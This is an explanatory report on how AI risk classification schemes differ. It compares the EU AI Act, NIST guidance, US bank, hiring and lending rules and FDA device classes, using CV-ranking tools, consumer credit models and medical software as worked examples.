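# What disagreements between AI risk classification schemes reveal

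## What a risk classification scheme is and how two can disagree

A risk classification scheme is a set of rules or guidance for judging how risky an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, usually by placing it in a class. Legislators, standards bodies, industry regulators and AI companies have all written such schemes, and the same system can be judged differently under each. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the European Union's AI law, lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use, one level below an outright ban. Under *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software has no class, and each employer works out how much risk it poses and how much to accept. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has a framework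 for its examiners (OCC, 2026) under which a bank's CV software could rank high or low depending on how much it does without a person. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks for their own most capable models, which cover dangers such as help in making biological weapons but do not address recruitment.

### Hazard, risk and class

A hazard is something that can cause harm. In CV-screening software, it might be a tendency, learned from old hiring records, to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history. Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The same tendency poses little risk while a firm tests the software on last year's applications, but much more once the software turns away thousands of people a month.

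The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the EU AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. NIST defines it almost the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Neither text specifies how to combine the two, and the choice can change how systems rank. Suppose system A has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing a harm scored at 10, and system B has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a harm scored at 10,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives both systems a score of 0.1, but ranking them by their worst possible harm puts B far ahead.

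A class, or tier, is one of the levels a scheme can assign, such as "high-risk" in the EU Act or "Critical" in OpenAI's framework. Schemes often assign a class without measuring risk. The EU Act, for example, puts CV software in its high-risk class because recruitment is on a list in the Act, and nobody first estimates the probability that a particular product will cause harm. A carefully tested product therefore gets the same class as a carelessly made one. So although the Act defines risk by probability and severity, it sorts systems by something closer to hazard, namely the kind of use and what could go wrong in it.

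Some of the harms would be hard to measure in any case. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann contrasts the Act with chemical safety law, which works with the probability of physical harm. The Act also counts discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of autonomy as risks, and it sets no numerical limit on how much bias is tolerable once a provider has taken precautions. Teichmann concludes that this has to be decided by political and ethical judgement, and that the Act divides the task among developers, standards bodies and regulators.

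### Four families of scheme

The EU AI Act is a regulation that binds both providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. It sorts AI systems into four levels: banned, high-risk with strict duties, limited-risk with duties to inform people, and minimal-risk with almost no duties. A separate class, general-purpose models with systemic risk, covers the most capable general models. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It groups the work of handling risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not assign risk classes.

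Sector regulators deal with AI within the industries they already supervise. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes US practice as decentralised, with the Food and Drug Administration classifying AI medical devices by their implications for patient safety and the road safety agency concentrating on self-driving vehicles. Some of these schemes are binding and others are advisory. A device maker cannot opt out of the FDA's classes, whereas the OCC's framework consists of considerations for examiners, most of them worded with "could" or "may", and banks need not set a separate limit for AI risk. The last family is the safety frameworks of AI companies, which are based on capability thresholds, meaning abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model has them. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so its commitment is largely to itself.

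### The parts of a scheme

A complete scheme has six parts: an object to classify, a set of harms that count, facts that trigger a class, a cut-off, someone who decides, and a consequence. The families of schemes differ on all six.

| Part | EU AI Act (systems) | NIST guidance | OCC framework | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system with a stated use | An AI system in its context | A bank's use of an AI system or agent | A model |
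| Harms that count | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment | Operational, compliance, credit and other bank risks | Severe, large-scale harm |
| Facts that trigger a class | Intended purpose; for some systems, product safety law | The organisation's own assessment | Consequences of failure, agency handed over, human oversight | Results of capability tests |
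| Cut-off | A place on one of the law's lists | None | Illustrative tiers | A capability threshold |
| Who decides | The provider, subject to national authorities | The organisation | The bank, with examiners reviewing | The company |
| Consequence | A ban, strict duties, a duty to inform, or nothing | A place in the order of priorities | Tighter or looser controls | Stronger safeguards |

The part of a scheme that readers most easily overlook is its object, the thing it classifies. A model is the trained program at the core, and a system is the model together with the software around it. A product, such as a surgical robot, may contain a system, and a use is what somebody does with it. CV software can involve several of these at once: a general-purpose language model, a recruitment system built on it, and an employer's practice of rejecting everyone below a certain score. The European Commission's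 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes into the high-risk class under Article 6 of the Act. The first covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product law and needs an outside assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, and CV software is classified this way.

What counts as a harm can change while the systems stay the same. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST is revising the framework partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An employer worried about biased CV software can still rank that hazard as high as it likes, but may find less in the revised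 text to prompt it. The EU, by contrast, added a ninth banned practice, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, in its amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which is marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). When the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the class of "nudification" apps changed, although they were no more harmful than the day before.

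A scheme can classify a system by its paperwork or by its behaviour. The EU's test for the Annex III route starts from intended purpose, the use a provider states for a system in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The OCC suggests looking at what happens if the system fails, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than at its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Technology still affects which guidance applies, because the OCC's framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems and leaves older kinds of model to a separate bulletin on model risk. A bank that replaced a statistical CV scorer with a language model would therefore come under different OCC guidance, even if the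 software did the same job.

NIST deliberately sets no cut-off. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear, on the grounds that tolerance depends on the context, the organisation and the law around it. It does suggest that a system that trains on personal data, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve earlier attention than one that only exchanges data with other machines. CV software fits both descriptions, so an employer that follows this suggestion would probably put it near the top of its list, but a competitor with the same software could rank it lower without breaking any rule.

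The question of who decides includes who decides within an organisation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission presents as a practical way to comply with the Act, addresses this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must divide up four responsibilities (oversight of risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the division in its safety framework. This makes company frameworks a little less private than they look, but it governs who answers for the risk, not how high the thresholds are.

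A risk class can have consequences that take effect only later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III uses. CV software is already on the high-risk list, but its provider's high-risk duties don't start until then.

### Five things people call disagreement

When people remark that two schemes disagree, they may have any of five situations in mind, and only one of them is a contradiction.

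Two schemes contradict each other when they give opposite answers to the same question. The EU Commission's draft guidelines and the OCC come close to this on whether a recruiter's sign-off makes CV software less risky. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft, a tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The OCC treats the degree of human oversight as one of the grounds for choosing a class. If a recruiter signed off on every rejection, the software's tier at a bank could therefore fall while its EU class stayed the same. This is still not a clear contradiction, because the EU class exists to protect applicants and the bank's tier exists mainly to manage the bank's own risks. A true contradiction requires the same object, the same harms and the same facts, and the table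 above shows how rarely two schemes match on all three.

Often one scheme does not classify a system at all. A company safety framework, for example, has no class for CV software, which does not mean that the software is low-risk. NIST says of measurement in general that failing to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low. The EU's minimal-risk class needs the same caution, because a system falls into it by appearing on none of the Act's lists. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications at or near the bottom, including spam filters, product suggestions and computer games. The class is surely right for a spam filter, but a new kind of system that no legislator had thought of may be classed as minimal-risk only because nobody has listed it yet.

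Two schemes can also use the same label for different things. "Risk" in the EU Act covers only harm, whereas NIST's definition also allows for positive consequences. The difference is small in practice, because NIST uses the likelihood and magnitude of harm when it considers negative impacts. Schemes can also use different labels for the same thing. The OCC's framework is about "Super Intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents, and that for now it covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI.

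Two risk classifications can seem to conflict when they apply to different things. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A spam filter can therefore be a minimal-risk system even if it is built on a very capable model that is classified as having systemic risk. Conversely, CV-screening software can be high-risk even if it is built on a small model with no special classification.

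Finally, two schemes can agree on the class but attach different duties to it. Both the EU and NIST recognise a class of unacceptable risk. The EU bans systems in this class, such as those used for social scoring. NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk well enough, but ignoring that advice is not in itself illegal. Duties can also differ within a single EU class. Between 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties will apply to CV software but not yet to high-risk AI inside products such as machinery.

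### What a difference shows, and what a match shows

Suppose two schemes put the same CV software in different classes. The difference may show very little, if two people applying a single scheme to that software would also have disagreed. Or it may expose an assumption built into only one of the schemes, such as that a human signature makes a hiring tool safer. In that case a reader learns more from the difference than from either class alone, because it shows which assumption the judgement depends on.

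When schemes assign the same class, their agreement justifies more confidence in it only to the extent that the schemes are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't help predict errors in the others. There is some reason to doubt that they are. The EU and NIST define the risk of harm in almost the same terms, and NIST took its wording in part from ISO 31000, an international standard on managing risk of any kind. Schemes with a common source can agree because they are right or because they repeat the same mistake.

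## Hiring and credit tools, classified by intended use

A CV-ranking tool scores or ranks applicants for a recruiter by how well their applications fit a vacancy. A consumer credit-scoring model uses facts such as a person's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. Both can disadvantage a whole group without any of its members finding out. To keep the comparison fair, we assume that a software firm built the ranker on a language model and sells it to employers, that a bank trained the credit model on its own past loans, and that a member of staff makes the final decision in both cases.

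### The order of tests in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 work through dozens of hiring and lending examples, which makes them the best available evidence of how the Act applies to these tools. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong sign of how the Commission will judge cases and expects national authorities to follow them. Some of the examples may still change. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and has promised a final version by the end of the year.

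The Act's risk classes apply only to AI systems, so a provider first has to establish whether its software is one. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the European Commission warns that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. A CV ranker built on a language model clearly qualifies. The credit model's status depends on how the bank built it. A model that learned its weights from past loans by machine learning is an AI system, whereas a scorecard whose points a credit manager set by hand may fall outside the Act, regardless of how many loans it decides. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have used for decades, is a borderline case.

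The Act's bans override its high-risk rules, so no safeguard can make software lawful if it meets the conditions of a ban. An ordinary CV ranker does not meet any of those conditions, but similar hiring software might. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety uses, and the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. It counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. Software that guesses a candidate's mood from a video interview could therefore be banned, while software that assesses the tone of a cover letter probably is not. For lenders, the most relevant ban is on social scoring. A model that marked borrowers down for behaviour unrelated to money could meet its conditions, but one that uses income and repayment records does not.

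If no ban applies, the provider turns to Annex III, which covers eight broad areas. Only the uses it names within each area are high-risk. The employment entry covers software for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Commission included it because recruitment is the main way into the labour market and employers know far more than applicants do. The credit entry covers software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score.

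One of the Commission's examples is almost identical to the CV ranker. The software compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters may overrule it, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could place women or candidates with disabilities lower. The recruiter's sign-off does not matter for this test because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose.

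Classification does depend on who uses the software. Software that compares a candidate's CV with a vacancy and suggests changes is outside Annex III if only the candidate sees the suggestions. So is software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs it privately. Much the same matching software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to refer people to employers or suggest vacancies to jobseekers. The calculation can be identical, but the agency's use of it affects who gets referred for a job.

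### The exemptions, and why neither tool gets one

Article 6(3) lets a provider take software out of the high-risk class even though its use is in Annex III. The software has to meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
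- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission states explicitly that these conditions apply without a separate assessment of whether the software poses a significant risk, or any risk. A provider could not leave the high-risk class by presenting strong evidence that its ranker treated men and women alike, but it could leave if its software met a condition, even if some risk remained. The Commission also interprets the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

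Applied to recruitment software, the draft produces these results:

| Software | Result under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Influences who advances |
| Organises CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Adds structure without judging anyone |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
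| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter chose | Exempt | Little influence on who succeeds |
| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Shapes who can succeed |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt | Looks only at completed decisions |
| Answers new employees' questions about company policy | Outside the recruitment entry | Hiring is already over |

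The distinctions are sensible but fine, and even the Commission confuses two of them. It describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory work. How often users make such mistakes is a separate question about reliability.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a candidate-ranking system into modules. The Commission treats the modules as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. For example, one module might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the vacancy and a third sort the results. The extraction module might be exempt on its own, but not as part of this system. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

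Even software that meets one of the conditions cannot be exempt if it profiles people. As in EU data protection law, profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. CV rankers and credit models do this to everyone they assess. The rule also covers profiling of people other than applicants. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions may qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

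The last test is whether any transparency duties apply, and a provider has to check this whatever the results of the earlier tests. These duties depend on what the software does, such as holding a conversation or generating an image, and they apply alongside any risk class. A tool that only ranks CVs has none, but one that interviewed applicants through an avatar would have to make clear that they were dealing with a machine.

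### Which borrowers and which loans

The credit model's class depends more on whom it evaluates than on how it works. The Annex III entry covers only natural persons (human beings, not companies), so a model that scores companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk. Small businesses are harder to classify. The European Commission states that sole traders count as natural persons, but it also gives an example in which a model that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A plumber who works alone could therefore be refused a loan because of a model that is not high-risk, even though the refusal would affect the plumber's household budget.

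The classification also depends on the type of loan. The Commission limits the entry to essential private services, which include bank accounts, ordinary loans, mortgages and increases in credit card limits. It leaves out premium credit cards, loans for share trading and special loans such as those for leisure or travel. If the bank used its model for both mortgages and holiday loans, the model would be high-risk. To avoid that class, a provider has to show that it intends the model only for non-essential services.

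Pricing alone is not high-risk, even when the pricing software takes a credit score as its input. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, an Irish law firm's reading of the draft, concludes that a separate system can use data from a high-risk one without becoming high-risk, as long as its own function stays strictly outside the list. Suppose the bank's model estimates that a borrower has a 4% chance of default, and a second program turns that estimate into an interest rate. Only the model that produced the estimate is high-risk. If the bank merges the two programs into one integrated process, the whole process is high-risk.

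The same boundary problem arises with software for bank capital requirements. EU law lets some banks use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Software used only for this is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the bank also uses it to decide on consumer loans, whichever purpose is the main one. If the bank had two linked systems, one for capital and one for lending, only the lending system would be high-risk. The Commission accepts that whether a bank has one system or two must be assessed case by case, so the classification can depend on how the bank's engineers divided the software.

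### Fraud detection in lending and in insurance

The credit entry in Annex III exempts software that detects financial fraud, but the neighbouring entry, on risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, has no such exception. The Commission attributes the difference to the wording of the Act and gives no policy reason.

The credit exception applies only if fraud detection is the software's main intended use. The Commission's typical example is software that detects forged identity documents or altered payslips. Such software stays outside the high-risk class even if the bank then uses its output in the credit decision. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering software, but this software usually doesn't need an exception because it does not assess creditworthiness.

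The two entries differ less than they seem to, because an insurer's stand-alone fraud detector is not high-risk either. It neither assesses an applicant's risk nor sets a premium. Software for checking claims also falls outside the insurance entry. The entries differ on software that combines fraud detection with assessing applicants. A lender's combined system can avoid the high-risk classification if fraud detection is its main purpose, but an insurer's is high-risk unless the fraud feature is distinct enough to count as a separate system.

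A plausible reason for the difference, although this is an inference, is that a forged payslip is evidence of both fraud and the borrower's ability to repay. Without an exception, nearly every fraud check on a loan application would risk becoming a credit assessment. Insurers look for much of their fraud when a customer makes a claim, which is after pricing and already outside the entry. The exception leaves honest borrowers with less protection. Someone whom the software wrongly flags as a fraudster may be refused a loan, just like someone with a poor credit score, but high-risk duties apply only to the software that produced the score.

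### Who decides, and when the duties begin

The provider classifies its own software, and national market surveillance authorities supervise. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before it puts the software on the market and must register it in an EU database. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified software to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider. In Ireland, the Central Bank is the authority for financial firms, and the law firm William Fry advises those firms to have strong evidence ready for each classification.

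The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the duty to register but shortened the form. It deleted two items, including the provider's short summary of its grounds for treating the software as not high-risk. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The public, including rejected applicants, will be able to see that a provider claimed an exemption but not why.

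A customer may also take on the provider's obligations by changing the software's intended purpose, for example if an employer buys software that only organises CVs and adapts it to rank applicants. This closes a loophole, but it also means that the software's class can change long after its original maker has finished work on it.

The amending regulation moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

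The delay also widens an exemption for older software. High-risk systems already on the market before the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. A firm that sells the first copy of its CV ranker in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new duties, while a competitor that launches an equivalent product in January 2028 has to meet them all. Both products are high-risk, and an applicant cannot easily tell which one ranked their CV.

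Transparency duties kept their earlier date. The law firm Steptoe confirms that they have generally applied since 2 August 2026, with a limited exception. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks must tell customers when they use a chatbot. A bank therefore already has to disclose a chatbot that takes loan applications, but the high-risk duties will not apply to a new credit model behind it for another year.

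### NIST's four functions

An employer or bank that follows NIST's framework works through the four functions to decide what to do with the tool, rather than looking it up on a list.

Under "govern", the organisation sets its policies, names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under "map", it describes what the ranker is for, which applicants it will affect, what harms it could cause, and how likely and serious each would be. Under "measure", it tests for those harms, for example by comparing how often the ranker shortlists men and women. Under "manage", it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most important risks first and records those that remain. Staff are supposed to repeat the work as conditions change, so the assessment of a tool can change too.

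Suppose two employers test the same ranker on the same set of past applications. Both find that it shortlists 30% of men and 25.5% of women, so the rate for women is 85% of the rate for men. The first employer decided in advance to accept any ratio above 80%, so it starts using the tool and checks it every quarter. The second had set its limit at 90%, so it puts the tool on hold. Both followed the guidance, but they reached opposite decisions from the same results because they set different tolerances.

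A single risk tolerance would be too strict for some organisations that use the framework and too lax for others. But letting each organisation set its own gives the decision to the party that gains from using the tool, while applicants bear most of the harm. An employer loses little if a ranker overlooks good candidates from one group, as long as enough good candidates remain. The framework encourages organisations to consult the people affected, but does not let them veto the result.

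### What American bank, lending and hiring rules look at

Most US rules on these tools predate the recent concern with AI. Many apply to any method of making decisions, with or without software, and few sort tools into risk classes.

Bank supervisors start from the bank's reliance on the model. Guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC in 2011 defined model risk as the potential for bad consequences when a bank bases decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. The risk rises with the model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its possible impact. The bank's credit model would rank near the top on most of these, because an error in it could affect thousands of loans. The CV ranker would probably rank much lower, since a poor shortlist seldom threatens a bank. The OCC also covers the two tools in different documents, because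 only the ranker uses generative AI. The EU puts both in the same class.

Fair-lending law protects borrowers by regulating how lenders behave. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age, and entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. A credit model is therefore judged by whether the bank using it treats people unlawfully and can explain its refusals. A bank that uses a model whose refusals nobody can explain would be in breach, even if the model is highly accurate. It is disputed whether unequal results are enough for a breach without unequal treatment. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing unequal results as a ground for liability from its rule.

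New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, calls for a published measurement. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. For a tool that selects people, the central figure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of a group divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

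impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For the ranker that shortlists 25.5% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 25.5 ÷ 30 = 0.85. That is above four-fifths (0.8), the threshold US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination in hiring. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a ratio of 0.5 would not in itself break that law, though publication might invite a lawsuit under other laws.

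Whether the city's law applies also depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. Under the city's rules, it applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached by other means. The law covers an employer that gives the ranker's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not one that gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. The EU Commission would regard the ranker as high-risk in both cases, since a score with 30% of the weight still appreciably influences the decision. The two schemes address much the same harm but classify the same tool differently because they require different amounts of influence.

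Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to the EU's approach. As enacted, it applied to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters including employment and lending, so it covered both tools. Developers and employers or lenders had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Employers and lenders also had to assess the tool's impact, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. The law connected the two American approaches by giving some legal protection to companies that followed NIST's framework. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow time to renegotiate the content. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to design such a law than as a guide to companies' current duties in Colorado.

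### The trouble with the pyramid

EU institutions often present the Act as a pyramid. The European Parliament's timeline shows four levels, with the bans at the top and minimal risk, labelled "not regulated", at the bottom. Some lawyers object that the pyramid misrepresents the Act because it implies that every system belongs to exactly one level.

An interviewing tool that scores candidates' spoken answers is high-risk because of its purpose, and if it speaks through an avatar, it also has transparency duties because of its behaviour. The high-risk layer and the transparency layer below it use different criteria, so a system can fall into both, just one or neither. A system can also leave the high-risk class through an exemption and keep its transparency duties. The top layer does exclude the others, since high-risk duties are irrelevant to a banned system.

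The bottom layer's label, "not regulated", is not quite right either. The European Union's amended AI Act requires all providers and deployers of AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, even if their software appears on no list. This duty is light, and data protection and discrimination laws usually matter more to a company.

The pyramid's error has practical consequences, even though its defenders can fairly say that it is a teaching aid and not legally binding. A compliance officer who finds that a recruitment chatbot is high-risk, and checks no further, will conclude that the duties start in December 2027 and miss the disclosure duty that has applied since August 2026.

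The pyramid also does not show who judged the risk, or when. For Annex III uses, legislators judged it in advance. They decided that software for evaluating job applicants poses a significant risk as a category, and a provider checks only whether its product belongs to that category. Even the exemptions, which the Commission describes as a way of fitting the class to the case, depend on fixed conditions. The provider has to identify and reduce the risks of its particular product only once the product is classed as high-risk. Under NIST's framework and bank guidance, by contrast, the organisation assesses its own case from the beginning, and the assessment determines how much work it has to do.

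Judging tools in advance makes the result predictable, makes it hard for a provider to argue its way out of a class, and keeps the class the same in every member state. However, the class does not reflect a product's quality or cover uses that are not yet on the list. The Commission can amend Annex III, and the Act provides for an annual review, but an amendment takes time. Case-by-case assessment can respond immediately to a badly built ranker or an unexpected use, but it depends on the competence and honesty of an organisation that usually wants to use the tool.

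### The verdicts

The classifications below assume that the CV ranker scores applicants and that the credit model supports decisions on ordinary consumer loans. Where US bank rules apply, they also assume that a US bank uses both tools.

| Scheme | CV-ranking tool | Consumer credit model | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk; duties from 2 December 2027 unless it is an older design | High-risk on the same terms, if it counts as AI | The use the provider intends |
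| NIST framework | No class; the employer decides | No class; the bank decides | The organisation's own tolerance for risk |
| US bank guidance | Probably a lower priority | Probably a high priority | Effect on the bank if the tool fails |
| US fair-lending law | Does not apply | No class; lawful or unlawful | How the bank treats borrowers and explains refusals |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Covered if the score carries enough weight; yearly bias audit | Does not apply | Weight of the score in the decision |
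| Colorado's 2024 text | High-risk | High-risk | Whether the tool is a substantial factor in an important decision |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | No class | No class | Dangerous abilities of the underlying model |

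## Medical AI, classified as a device

A CV ranker is high-risk in the EU because the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Medical software is classified in two steps, because legislators in Europe and the US regulated medical devices decades before they turned to AI. Regulators first decide whether the software is a medical device, and then which class of device it is.

Three systems show how much classifications vary. Stroke software analyses CT scans of the brain and alerts a specialist when it finds signs of a blocked artery. A diagnosis tool uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to suggest possible diagnoses to a doctor. A general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions on almost any subject, including people's symptoms.

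### Device classes in the United States

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places each type of device in one of three classes according to how much regulation it needs. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, must meet general requirements like registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, which may include performance tests and label warnings. Class III is for devices that support life or carry the greatest risks, and their makers must show that each one is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, before selling it.

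Makers bring most class II devices to market through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, however low its risk, unless the FDA agrees to create a new type for it in class I or II through a route called De Novo.

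Viz.ai took the De Novo route with its stroke software in 2018. It gave the FDA a study comparing the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 CT images, along with evidence that the software alerted stroke specialists sooner. The FDA created a class II device type for it, which later stroke tools can use as a predicate. Under the type's definition, the software may notify clinicians that a scan needs urgent attention, but it may not point to a place in the image or remove any scan from the normal queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so a stroke that the software misses should be found no later than it would have been without the software.

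### The exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress took some software for health professionals out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how it reads the exemption. Software has to meet all four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors;
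- it works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decisions or recommends options to them;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Stroke software fails the first condition because it analyses an image. The FDA also classifies software as a device if it instead reads a radiologist's written findings and indicates whether to move the patient to a major stroke centre, because the output is specific and the decision is urgent.

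The diagnosis tool can be exempt if it offers the doctor several possible diagnoses and shows its reasons. If it offers only one, because the alternatives are highly improbable, it is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. This is a change from the 2022 guidance, under which only software that offered a list of options could qualify for the exemption. The law firm Covington reports in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) that critics said the old policy pushed developers to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines supported a single best course. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law or explained how to judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Developers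 have to work that out for themselves, and the FDA could withdraw its leniency without any change in the law.

Urgency can turn an otherwise lightly regulated tool into a fully regulated one. The FDA's examples of tools it will leave alone include software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry cannot check the basis of a recommendation.

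Whether a tool counts as a device can also depend on what it discloses. One exempt example is a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs by reported outcomes in clinical studies and gives the doctor the full study reports. A very similar tool that ranks depression treatments is a device, because it does not supply the reports or show which studies best match the patient. The developer of the depression tool could probably get it exempted by showing doctors that material, without changing its recommendations.

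### A chatbot without a medical purpose

The exemption covers only tools for health professionals. The FDA treats software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers as a device, which seems to include a chatbot that interprets symptoms. But the maker of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended the product for diagnosis, and the law firm Frier Levitt observes that the guidance does not directly address medical chatbots.

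ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can use health records its users upload, makes the question harder. OpenAI states in its marketing that the product is not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. *AI in Medicine* (2026), a commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that such a statement cannot by itself keep a product outside FDA regulation. The FDA's rules partly support this argument, because they let the agency infer a maker's intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from its label. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot with no health features, where the main evidence of a medical purpose is what users choose to type.

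The FDA is looking for another approach, and on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments open until 19 October (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, the paper would rate a function on two scales. One runs from giving information without directing any action, through directing an action, to acting with full autonomy. The other measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. A chatbot that explained what a migraine is would rate low on both, while one that told a user to stop taking a heart medicine would rate fairly high on the first and high on the second. The discussion paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority for such an approach.

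### The regulators' matrix

These two scales resemble a matrix that medical device regulators had already agreed on. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the US and the EU, published it in 2014 for software that is a medical device in its own right. The matrix combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role the software's output plays in care. Category IV has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least.

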